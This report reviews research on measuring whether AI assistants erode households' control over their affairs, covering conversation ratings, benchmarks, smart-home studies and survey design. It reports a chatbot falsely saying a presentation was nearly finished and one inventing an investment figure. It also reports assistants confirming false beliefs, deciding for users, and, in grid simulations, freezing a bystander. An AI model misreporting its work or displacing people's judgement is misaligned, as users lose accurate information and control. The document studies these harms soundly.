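| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Angela calmed down enough to see a situation clearly |
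| Relational | Deal with other people | Teddy prepared for an interview by having AI analyse the other person's profile |
| Structural | Deal with complex systems and institutions | Koh learned enough about autism services to judge a son's clinicians |

Structural gains were less common than other gains, even though Google's conversation data showed that people ask AI about government services far more often than the time they spend on those services would suggest. This may be because a chatbot can improve a letter to the benefits office but can't make the office read it. Participants also rarely felt more able to influence society. Elsa, a German actor and support worker, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

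People kept using chatbots after serious errors. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and went on using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. "It isn't supposed to be reliable," he said. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people weigh errors against the agency they feel they have gained, and that trust explains their behaviour less well than researchers assume. Sal's case suggests that survey questions about trust can mislead anyone measuring control. He distrusted the chatbot and was still slow to notice the mistake,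 so a family that says it doesn't trust its assistant may not be checking its answers either.

The finding about errors is limited because the researchers recruited people who were using chatbots every day, so anyone who had given up after a serious error could not have taken part. The study shows that some people keep using chatbots after serious errors, but not how many.

Many participants worried about becoming dependent. Travis, who was delighted with AI's help in data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb". Valerie, who now had time for two-hour lunches with colleagues, didn't want to become "too reliant". Uli, who used chatbots for emotional support after a medical diagnosis, thought he might "drift away completely". They did not plan to change how they used AI, so worry about dependence is a poor sign that a household will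 soon go back to making its own decisions.

The size of the gain people reported also depended on how their lives were going. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from friends and family. She called the chatbot her "big sister" and reported some of the most intense gains in the study. Isaac, who had a secure upbringing and already felt in charge of his life, used AI narrowly and reported no gain. A survey that ranked households by how much control AI had given them would put Angela far above Isaac, although he could probably manage much better if the service closed. Her gain may still be real, since she had little other help. But she would also lose the most if the service closed, which is a reason to ask people what other help they have.

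Participants may be wrong about what AI caused. Charmaine credited AI with her higher pay, for example, but she might have earned a rise anyway. The fieldwork also predates the widespread use of agents that act alone, so it mostly concerns people who asked for help and read the reply. For four participants in each city, the researchers also interviewed a friend or relative alongside them, to find differences between what people said about their AI use and what others had seen. This method would suit households well.

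### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for loss of control in a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They rated each conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the examples are invented.

| | What the AI might do | Example | Moderate | Severe |
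|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Confirm a false or doubtful belief | Agrees that a teacher is plotting against the child | About 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | Decide for the person what is right or who is good | Rules that the grandmother is selfish | About 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | Take over a decision or act that expresses the person's values | Writes the message that ends contact with a relative | About 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

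Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

Action distortion is the closest of the three to delegating household decisions. It was the most common at the moderate level but the rarest at the severe level. The definitions may partly explain this. To be rated severe, a person has to outsource many decisions across different areas of life, and the researchers could see only one conversation at a time. A parent who asks about the school, the bank and a family quarrel in three separate chats might never be rated severe.

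Rates varied greatly by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (Anthropic's chart shows closer to 9.5 percent), as did about 5 percent of those about health. The chart shows about 3 percent for legal and government matters. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. The overall average therefore understates the rate for a household that uses Claude mainly for personal matters and official letters.

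### How far to trust the ratings

AI models, not people, read the 1.5 million conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the disempowerment potential of each on a four-step scale from none to severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability. All four were associated with higher rates of disempowerment potential.

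To check the larger model, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. The model matched 74 percent of them exactly and came within one step on 96 percent. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because two ratings picked at random on a four-step scale would be within one step of each other 62.5 percent of the time. With only one human rater, we also can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

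Fifty conversations are too few to verify rates as low as one in 1,300. If the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe cases it reported, and a check of fifty would almost certainly miss them. The first filter, by contrast, leads to undercounting. In a separate test, it discarded about 12 percent of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe in some respect. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise. The differences between topics are more dependable, because only an unusual error would make relationship advice look many times riskier than programming.

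### Potential and actual disempowerment

A rating of "severe" describes what a conversation could lead to. Sharma and colleagues compare such a conversation to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The patient could lose control, but whether they do depends on how the doctor acts. Similarly, an assistant that writes a parent's entire message to a relative creates the potential for action distortion, but no distortion occurs if the message expresses what the parent wanted to say.

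The researchers looked for remarks in the same conversation suggesting that the potential distortion had actually occurred. For example, someone might report having sent a message and add "it wasn't me", or describe a step they took because of a false belief. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations (about one in 2,100) and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent (about one in 5,600). They detected no actual distortion of value judgements.

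The researchers think these figures are likely a lower bound, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but the ratings can also include false alarms, and the researchers had only a handful of genuine examples to check them against. People who act on a false belief are especially hard to count, because most of those the study identified still held the belief.

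### Why one conversation cannot show a household's course

A rate per conversation can't be turned into a rate per household. Suppose 1,000 households each have 1,300 conversations a year, and one conversation in 1,300 is severe. Those 1,000 severe conversations could be a small risk to every household, with one in each, or a crisis in ten households, with 100 in each.

A single conversation also doesn't show whether a family is gaining or losing control. For example, a transcript of Claude writing to the benefits office doesn't show whether the family used to write such letters itself, or whether the other parent read this one before it was sent. *Who's in Charge?* examines each conversation in isolation, partly for privacy, and calls for interviews and for analysis of several sessions from the same person.

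Public chat records are hard to link to individual users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, matched conversations in one open dataset by scrambled internet address. This gave about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of fewer than one and a half each. The paper presents its results for individual users with caution. Several members of a household may also share one address.

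*ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for AI that works alongside people, recommends measuring over repeated interactions whether users can still understand, choose, refuse and correct. It also calls for baselines and several scores instead of one. Applying this to a household would require consent from everyone whose affairs appear in the chats, a record that begins before the household starts using the assistant, and a way to tell who is typing.

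### A rise with no known cause

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

Personal topics became more common in that period, but the rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so the shift in topics can't be the whole explanation. New Claude models came out around the time of the sharpest rise, but the increase took months, and a new model alone should have caused an immediate change. People may also have grown more willing to confide in an AI.

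The people giving feedback, or their reasons for giving it, may also have changed. For example, suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 600 complaints about basic failures and 20 risky conversations. If a better model cut those complaints to 200, the risky share would rise from 2 percent to 3.3 percent without anyone behaving differently. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations. The trend is a good reason to collect better data, but it doesn't show that people were losing control.

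### When people prefer the riskier conversations

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. They did so less often than average when they appeared to have acted on the AI's advice or adopted its judgements. But in cases of reality distortion, users who had acted on a false belief still gave a thumbs up more often than average.

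The fall in approval is less informative than it looks, because researchers often identified actual action distortion by the person's expressed regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The result for value judgements is even weaker, since the team never found a genuine example to check that rating against. The high ratings for potential distortion don't have this problem, but they come only from people who chose to give feedback, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

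A satisfaction survey could therefore be misleading. Suppose one assistant tells a parent that the school is entirely to blame for a dispute, and another asks what the teacher said. The parent may well prefer the first assistant that evening and learn only at the next meeting that it was wrong. If the parent never learns, the rating stays high. Households that report rising satisfaction may be gaining or losing control, so researchers should ask again after the advice has had consequences.

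Companies use human preferences to train AI, which could make assistants more likely to encourage people to give up their judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented conversations and a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that encouraged people to do this. That is mildly reassuring, but it also means this kind of training won't solve the problem.

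### The case for letting someone else decide

People may rate these conversations highly because they wanted someone to decide for them and had good reason to. In one of the 360 invented conversations, a person has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply tells the person to eat at once, rest for ten minutes and work for 45. The other gives much the same advice but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The study classes only the first reply as disempowering.

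Many people would prefer the first reply, and it's hard to see what they lose by it. The decision is small, they can ignore the advice, and they were trying to avoid another question. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also found that their grading model sometimes graded otherwise identical advice differently only because one version included a phrase such as "you know best", so its grades partly measure politeness.

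This objection is strong for meals and deadlines, but weaker when someone defers on a matter they care about deeply, or when deferring once makes it harder to decide next time. *When History Overrides Intent* suggests that researchers can tell these cases apart by checking whether people can revise an earlier direction and keep authority over what the AI then does. A parent who told the assistant to handle the school's emails in January may have made a sensible choice. If the parent wants to take over in June and the assistant's drafts keep following January's instructions, the family has lost authority it didn't agree to give up. Researchers could also return a month later, tell people how the decision turned out, and ask whether they would defer again.

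### Testing the assistant instead of the person

*HumanAgencyBench* tests how assistants behave, so it doesn't have to infer what people are thinking. Sturgeon and colleagues chose six behaviours that they think support agency, and had a language model write 500 messages from imaginary users for each. A second model scores each reply by deducting points from ten, and the average is converted to a percentage. The last column gives the average for the main study's 25 models, released between February 2024 and August 2025.

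| Behaviour | What the test looks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for a crucial fact that the user left out | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an odd but harmless value, such as a love of palindromes | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out one false statement in a paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39% |
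| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become a partner or personal adviser | 33% |

To check the scoring, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scoring model reached 0.58 with the average human score, while individual people reached only 0.32 with the average of the others. The model is therefore a fair substitute for the average of many people's scores, but the low human figure also shows that people agree little about what supports agency.

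Sturgeon and colleagues later ran 600 of the tests on nine models from 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.3, both well above the main study's best score of 54.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro came third with 44.2. GPT-5.4 scored 38.7, lower than GPT-5's 48.5 on the full set, so newer models are not reliably better. In the main study, Anthropic's models had the best overall scores but were the worst at respecting unusual values. Their scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from about 90 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

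The nine models scored between 6.5 and 21.1 points higher with an instruction to support the user's autonomy than with one to follow requests directly and avoid unnecessary questions. The gap was widest for deferring important decisions, at 30 points on average. Companies that build household apps write their own instructions, which customers usually can't see, so a model's published score may not describe the assistant a family uses.

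A high-scoring assistant is not always what people need. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that an experienced user may prefer a quick answer based on a guess to a clarifying question, and they discourage treating the benchmark as a score to maximise. All the tests are in English. Each involves one message and one reply, so they can't measure what happens when an assistant asks for the grandmother's hospital date every time and a tired parent confirms whatever it suggests.

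Researchers would have to vary the assistant's behaviour and measure the family's control to learn how one affects the other. Sturgeon and colleagues propose randomised trials and give education as an example. In a household version, some families would get an assistant told to hand important decisions back, and others would get the same assistant told to be direct. After a year, researchers would compare how many planted mistakes each group caught and how well the families managed their paperwork without the assistant. They should also ask the families how satisfied they were, since those that did worse might well be happier.

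## Who keeps control within the household

An assistant can give a household more control over its affairs while one member loses control. Suppose one parent in the example household installs the assistant on a phone that nobody else can unlock. The assistant pays the bills on time, and that parent can see and change everything. The other parent, who used to turn up the heating by hand, now has to ask. The grandmother's letters from the benefits office go to an inbox she can't open. An interviewer who spoke only to the parent with the phone would record a gain in control. The delegation rate wouldn't show the problem either, because it doesn't depend on who chose to delegate.

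### Asking who decides

Development economists faced this problem long before AI, because a project that raises a family's income may leave the wife with no say in how the family spends it. In the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover many low- and middle-income countries, married women aged 15 to 49 answer questions about who makes decisions on their own health care, large household purchases, and visits to family or relatives. EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, gives the health care question as "Who usually makes decisions about health care for yourself". The possible answers are the woman herself, her husband or partner, the two of them jointly, or someone else.

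The DHS Program's *Participation in Decision Making* counts a woman as taking part in a decision if she makes it alone or jointly with her husband. The surveys report the share of women who take part in each of three decisions, in all three, and in none. If an answer is missing, the scoring assumes that someone else decides. Since a revision in 2014, married men have also answered the questions on health care and large purchases. Before that, the surveys asked men who *should* have the greater say. The same revision dropped a question about daily household purchases, which would have been the most obvious one for detecting an assistant that orders the groceries.

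The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index is more detailed. *User Guide on the Project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (Pro-WEAI)* (Seymour, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with ten equally weighted indicators, such as workload, group membership and control over income. A person who passes at least eight counts as empowered. For decisions about earning a living, interviewers ask who normally makes them, how much input the person has, and how much the person could take part if they wanted to. A woman who works with the family's poultry but leaves the decisions to her husband can therefore pass this indicator if she feels able to step in.

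Interviewers question both partners, so researchers can subtract the woman's score from the man's. But this gap counts for little in the overall index, which is 90 percent women's empowerment and 10 percent parity. A couple achieves parity if the woman is empowered or scores at least as high as her partner.

In an invented sample of 100 couples, 70 women are empowered, while the other 30 women and their husbands each pass five indicators, for a score of 0.5. The empowerment part of the index is the share of women who are empowered plus the share who are not multiplied by their average score, or 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Every couple has parity, so the index is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.865. If those 30 husbands passed eight indicators and their wives still passed five, the index would fall only to about 0.855, so anyone adapting it to AI should publish the gap between partners separately.

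### When partners give different answers

In a survey of 421 farming couples in the Philippines, spouses disagreed about who made a given decision 50.2 percent of the time, according to the World Bank's *Why do spouses disagree about who makes household decisions?* Women were 17 percent more likely than their husbands to report a joint decision. When spouses had to name the one person with the final say in a disagreement, 80 percent gave the same answer.

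The researchers conclude that spouses mean different things by "deciding". Women may count taking part in the discussion, while men may count only having final authority. A lack of information seems a poor explanation for the disagreement, because couples agreed less often about activities they both took part in. Missing information could matter more with an AI assistant, since a parent can't see a setting on someone else's phone the way a farmer can see what a spouse has planted.

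Couples' disagreements about who decides can also run mostly in one direction. *The role of gender power relations on women's health outcomes* compares the answers of 356 couples in Tanzania. In 57.9 percent of them, the husband said his wife could decide to visit friends or family and she said she could not. The reverse happened in 2 percent. When couples disagreed about decisions on the woman's own health, though, it was more often the wife who said she could decide and the husband who said she could not, so neither partner's answers can safely stand in for the other's.

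### Adding an AI system to the possible answers

A survey could ask, "Who usually decides which electricity tariff you are on: you, your partner, both of you jointly, someone else, or an AI system?" The AI option would be confusing by itself, because members of a household could describe the same arrangement differently. The parent who set up the assistant might answer "me", the second parent might answer "an AI system", and the grandmother might name the first parent. The usual scoring would count the second parent as not taking part in the decision, whether they had gladly handed over the job or had no access to the account.

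Interviewers should also ask who gave the assistant its instructions, who has the final say when someone disagrees with it, and whether the person could change the tariff if they wanted to. They should record "I don't know" as a separate answer. If researchers applied the usual rule for missing answers to it, a parent who had never heard of the March switch would look the same as one who knew that their partner had arranged it.

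### How helping one person can disempower another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves someone else, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They use "empowerment" to mean the influence a person's actions have on future states of the world. If two people are locked in separate rooms and only one has a key, that person has more empowerment, even if they never leave.

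The formal measure is the mutual information between actions and later states, which is how much better we can predict what happens later if we know what the person did. For actions *a* and later states *s*, it is Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*|*a*) log₂[*p*(*s*|*a*)/*p*(*s*)], in bits.

Suppose the grandmother has a thermostat with two buttons and presses each half the time. "Warmer" takes her room to 22 degrees and "cooler" takes it to 18. Knowing which button she pressed raises the probability of the resulting temperature from one half to one, so her empowerment is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If the assistant resets the room to 20 degrees whatever she presses, her empowerment is zero. If it does this half the time, her empowerment is 0.5 bits.

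She might be comfortable at 20 degrees, so a question about comfort could miss her loss of control. But measuring control in bits ignores what she cares about. A choice between two brands of salt would also give her one bit, and so would a choice between two doctors.

Yang and colleagues simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and helping to reach it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

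| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both extremes, 27 and 96 percent, come from the assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant was trained on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone. Neglect also left some bystanders worse off. In one layout, the assistant left a bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box would not have helped the user.

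These results come from grid simulations, so they can't be used to estimate how many families have this problem. The simulated people follow fixed route-planning rules, so the bystander can't complain, bargain or unplug the assistant. The percentages also depend on how the layouts were generated. The program placed boxes around the user and kept the other boxes off the bystander's route, so the bystander often started with a clear path that could then be blocked. The more useful result is that the same layouts produced very different rates depending on what the assistant was trained to do.

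In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the empowerment of both people. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did worse. A company selling a household assistant would face the same choice between serving one person and serving both if the parent who pays for it wants the heating at 19 degrees and the grandmother wants 22.

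### One account, several people

Field research on smart homes has found a similar division among real people. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, distinguish "pilot" users, who configure a home's devices, from "passenger" users, who don't. Their survey and interviews suggest that this arrangement is common in shared homes and that the home comes to reflect the pilot's values. According to research by Geeng and Roesner, summarised in *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020), the person in charge is usually a man, and others rely on him to make changes.

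For *User Perceptions and Experiences with Smart Homes*, Schulz, Youssef and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people in 16 shared homes to mark their devices on a floor plan. Most of those who ran the system drew the connections between devices, while the others mainly drew separate devices. "I'm the one who just uses it," one of the others wrote. That person could probably turn on a lamp but would struggle to find out why it keeps turning itself off. The researchers recruited through a smart-home provider's Facebook group, so the difference in knowledge may be larger than in most homes.

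Passengers can also be content. One participant who had thought the technology unnecessary came to find it "a relief". Passengers also avoid the work of maintaining the system. They lose control when they want something changed and can neither change it themselves nor get someone else to do it. In the talk *Control in Context* (2026), a participant explains that if they add a routine in one app, their wife "can't change it". An ordinary wall switch could let her bypass the app. The accompanying paper, by Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026), describes people falling back on physical controls when automation fails.

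Control depends on authority as well as technical skill. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, participants were under observation at work, but most managed their own devices at home. Even so, men held the main controls in many of the workers' households.

*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) found a more severe imbalance in Jordan, where it compared 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 from 2025. Most domestic workers there are migrant women who can't resign without their employer's written approval, which makes it risky to object to a camera. A data protection law passed in 2023 made people more aware of privacy, but private homes get little oversight, and some households used the law to justify their monitoring. A survey that counts only relatives as household members would leave out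 a live-in worker, who may have less control than anyone else in the home.

### Children and older relatives

Sometimes it is right for one person's assistant to handle another's affairs. Participants in *Strangers in the Room* (2020), who discussed scenarios involving smart devices, worried that parents would use them to control teenagers too closely. The participants thought the devices' advantages outweighed concerns about relatives' autonomy. The relatives might disagree, so researchers need to ask them.

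The grandmother may be better off now that the parent's assistant completes her benefit form, but the claim is about her health and money. She should be able to see what the assistant sends in her name, correct it and choose someone else to help. Otherwise, she could lose access to the records of her claim if she falls out with the parent who holds the account.

A child's control should be judged against what children of that age usually decide. A ten-year-old shouldn't control the bills, but could reasonably know what the assistant tells the school about them and be able to object. Leaving contact with the school to the assistant would be more worrying at sixteen, when many teenagers write to teachers themselves.

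Interviewers should talk to each household member alone, because a grandmother, for example, may find it hard to say that she dislikes the assistant while the parent who installed it is listening. Schulz and colleagues asked the person who ran the smart home to leave the video call while they talked to the others.

### Two measures for a household

One useful measure is the share of members who can change or stop what a system does. Researchers first need a list of everyone in the home. *Further Exploring Communal Technology Use in Smart Homes* (2020) used a survey that asked people to introduce their household with a nickname for each person. Researchers would then ask each member to show, without the account holder's help, how they would change the next order or turn off an automatic setting. Here are invented results for the three adults:

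| | Could change or stop it before the assistant | Can change or stop it now | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | One parent | All three, by voice | 33% → 100% |
| Heating | All three | The parent with the account | 100% → 33% |
| The grandmother's benefit claim | The grandmother | The parent with the account | 33% → 33% |

The average is 56 percent both before and after, even though the grandmother has gained a say over the groceries and lost control of her heating and her claim. Researchers should therefore record who can act as well as how many can. They should also note what people would have to give up to act, since a parent who can stop the heating schedule only by cancelling the whole service may never do so.

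The other measure is the gap between members' accounts of who decides. *Husband and Wife Perspectives on Farm Household Decision-making Authority* describes a method used in rural Tanzania, where spouses separately divided ten beans to show how much authority each had over a decision. The gap is the number of beans the husband gives his wife minus the number she gives herself, so it runs from −10 to +10. A difference of less than two beans counts as agreement.

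In a household version, each adult would divide ten beans among the members and the assistant. If the account holder gives the other parent four beans for the heating and the other parent gives themselves none, the gap is +4. The account holder thinks the other parent has a say, but the other parent disagrees. Researchers should report gaps for each household separately, because a gap of +4 in one home and −4 in another would average to zero.

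Partners often disagreed before they had AI, so a change in how much they disagree is more informative than the amount itself. Full agreement can also be misleading, since both parents may agree that one of them decides everything. Giving the other parent a login would be an easy way to test how much the assistant contributes to the problem. If that parent still doesn't feel free to change the heating, the problem is between the two parents, and a better app won't solve it.

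## Whether these measures would give warning before national averages

In the example household, the average share of adults who could change a decision stayed at 56 percent while the grandmother lost control of her heating. National averages can hide losses in the same way. Household measures would be most useful if they changed before those averages did, when fewer families had lost control and more could still regain it.

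### Why national averages move late

Suppose researchers score how well every household in a country handles bills and official letters without AI, and all households start with the same score. Over a year, scores fall by 40 percent in 5 percent of households and rise by 2 percent in the other 95 percent. The mean changes by 0.05 × (−40) + 0.95 × 2, or −0.1 percent, which looks like no change.

The loss barely shows in the mean because it is concentrated in a few households and small gains in others cancel most of its effect. The mean would have fallen by 2 percent without those gains. For it to fall by 5 percent even with the gains, about one household in six would have to lose 40 percent of the skill.

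Job losses are also concentrated, in this case among young workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 US firms. Since ChatGPT came out, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year. These workers made up only 7.4 percent of employment in the sample, so their losses barely affect the total.

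AI may not have caused the fall in junior hiring. The lab cites a Danish study that found the same age pattern but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI, and another study that attributes the fall to remote work. Whatever the cause, anyone watching only total employment would have missed the change.

Averages can also lag because official statistics leave out unpaid household work. A parent who can no longer complete a benefit form without AI still earns the same wage and works the same hours. The questions about AI planned for the American Time Use Survey would record some of this work, but not whether the parent could do it without AI.

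### Korean workers who saved time without producing more

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, describe a change at work that productivity statistics could miss. In May and June 2025, they surveyed 5,512 Korean workers online, with a sample designed to represent the national workforce. People who had used generative AI for work in the past week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the reduction was 1.4 percent.

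The survey also asked people to rate their current output, with their output before AI set at 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, or practically zero. Users spent 1.3 percentage points more of their work time on leisure. Suh and Oh conclude that people mostly used the time they saved to rest, which is likely when a salaried worker has a fixed amount to do. An employer who pays for the same hours and gets the same output will report no change in productivity.

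The sizes of the effects are less reliable than the general finding. People were estimating from memory what their work had been like before AI. A correlation near zero means that those who saved more time did not produce more than those who saved less, but everyone's output could still have risen. However, 36 percent of users said theirs had fallen, which resting during the saved time would not by itself explain. The figures also conflict. The paper reports that professionals had the largest average saving of any major occupational group, at about 2.8 percent, but it gives a higher average for all users, which is impossible.

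The change that did not show up in productivity figures was probably good for many of these workers. Suh and Oh found that workers who saved more time reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even among those with the same change in output. A flat average can therefore hide a gain as easily as a loss, so household measures would need to distinguish gains from losses.

### What a leading indicator has to show

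A leading indicator has to change early enough for someone to respond. If a family starts missing the assistant's mistakes only a week before it loses a benefit, a warning based on those missed mistakes would come too late for anyone to relearn how to read the benefit letters.

The indicator also has to predict the later loss of control. Families whose score worsens should be more likely to lose control afterwards than similar families whose score doesn't. The prediction should be better than one based only on how often the family uses AI, which is far easier to find out. The loss must also be measured separately from the indicator. For example, catching fewer planted mistakes this year might predict a fall in unaided skill next year, but confirming that would take a separate test of unaided skill.

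Finally, an indicator should rarely give false alarms, which is difficult when few households are heading for a loss. Suppose 50 households in 1,000 will lose control within a year. An indicator flags 80 percent of them and 10 percent of the others:

| | Will lose control | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 30 percent of the flagged families are heading for a loss. That may be enough to justify offering families a free session with an adviser, but not telling them they are losing control of their affairs.

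The same indicator could work better as a warning for a whole country. It would flag about 10 percent of households if none were heading for a loss, compared with 13.5 percent here. Researchers could detect that rise with a large survey, without identifying which alarms were false, as long as the false-alarm rate stayed the same from year to year. A winter in which many parents were ill could also raise the share of households flagged, so researchers would need to know how much it normally varies.

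### No measure has passed for AI

No household measure has yet passed these tests for AI, and few studies have a suitable design. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), a paper on attention and delegation, reports that no study has tracked the same people over several years of AI use while measuring their attention or their ability to write. This absence isn't evidence for or against a decline, though the paper calls it "more troubling than reassuring".

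Most available evidence compares different people at a single point in time. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews surveys that link heavier AI use with weaker critical thinking, but points out that the surveys don't show that skills declined. People who already found critical thinking difficult may use AI more.

*When Thinking Is Outsourced*, a survey of Chinese university students, could not determine whether the pattern of reliance it found was lasting or a stage that students pass through as they gain experience. If it is a stage, an indicator based on it would give false alarms by flagging many people who were about to become more independent. The paper recommends following students for a semester or longer.

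Following people over time isn't enough to detect a loss of skill if the study doesn't measure skill. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes a survey in which Subramanya and colleagues questioned knowledge workers twice. Heavier AI use was associated with dependence, and dependence with a feeling that one's skills were fading. The survey didn't test those skills, so a worried expert and a person who really had forgotten how to do the job could have given the same answer.

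Liu and colleagues present their experiments as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but they tested people within minutes, so the results can't show which early signs predict a loss a year later.

Some projects already publish regular figures. Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes a survey, repeated every two months in many countries, that covers trust in AI, its use for personal advice and whether agents act without human oversight. Jackson calls some of the questions an early warning system for social and political tension. For example, people might demand new rules if they expected AI to lower the cost of living and then saw prices rise. This is a reasonable use of opinion data, but the survey measures perceptions, and people's trust in an assistant can grow even as they lose control of it. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard of gradual disempowerment metrics,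 covers the economy, culture and society at large, not individual homes.

### Trying the tests on older technologies

Researchers can test an indicator without waiting for years of data on AI. They can try it on a technology whose effects are already on record, using only the information that was available at each date.

Automatic bill payment is a good case for testing whether a household measure gives early warning. Sexton's electricity records cover 17 years but don't show whether anyone read the bills, so researchers would need a utility that also recorded when customers logged in. They could flag households that used to open their bill every month and then didn't open one for six months. They might then check whether the flag predicts that a household will pay an obvious overcharge for a year. Researchers would choose the six-month threshold using half of the customers, then test it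 on the other half. Customers who never enrolled in automatic payment would show how often people ignore bills and overpay without it.

Aviation has even better records, because airlines log when the autopilot is on and regularly test pilots in simulators. An airline could check whether pilots who flew less by hand one year were worse at keeping track of the plane's position the next. For satellite navigation, Dahmani and Bohbot's retest of 13 drivers after three years was the right kind of study but had far too few people.

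The welfare scandals are useful for testing an indicator based on appeals. In Australia, tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's income averaging while the scheme was still running, so a count of reversals on that ground could have given warning. In the Netherlands, however, the courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years, so the same count would have missed the harm. A proper test would also include many schemes that never became scandals, because an indicator chosen to fit two scandals may have given false alarms in those schemes.

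One study that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites found that hiring of young workers fell after ChatGPT's release, but that some of the trends may have started earlier. Similarly, a household indicator that begins to fall before families get an assistant might be responding to something else, such as rising rents.

An indicator that works for older technology might not work for AI. Satellite navigation only finds routes, whereas an AI assistant may pay a family's bills, read their letters and also help the family check them. But an indicator that failed in the older cases of bills, cockpits and appeals would be a poor choice for an expensive new study.

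### Repeated surveys and a panel of households

The US Census Bureau already runs a fast household survey, the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey. The Department of Commerce (2026) expects 13,564 people to respond in each round and to spend about 20 minutes each on the questions. Each round uses a new, independent sample, so researchers can't follow the same families.

Such a survey could still detect a concentrated loss if it included a skill test and published more than the mean score. Suppose scores average 100, with a standard deviation of 20, before the losses in the first example. Those losses lower the mean by 0.1 points, which is too little to distinguish from sampling noise of about 0.24 points in the difference between two rounds. But they raise the share of households scoring below 60 from 2.3 to 4.4 percent, which a survey of this size would easily detect.

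That is a cheap improvement, and any agency that tests skills should make it. However, it would miss families that fell from excellent to average, and it couldn't show what happened in a family before its score dropped. For that, researchers need a panel, a study that returns to the same households.

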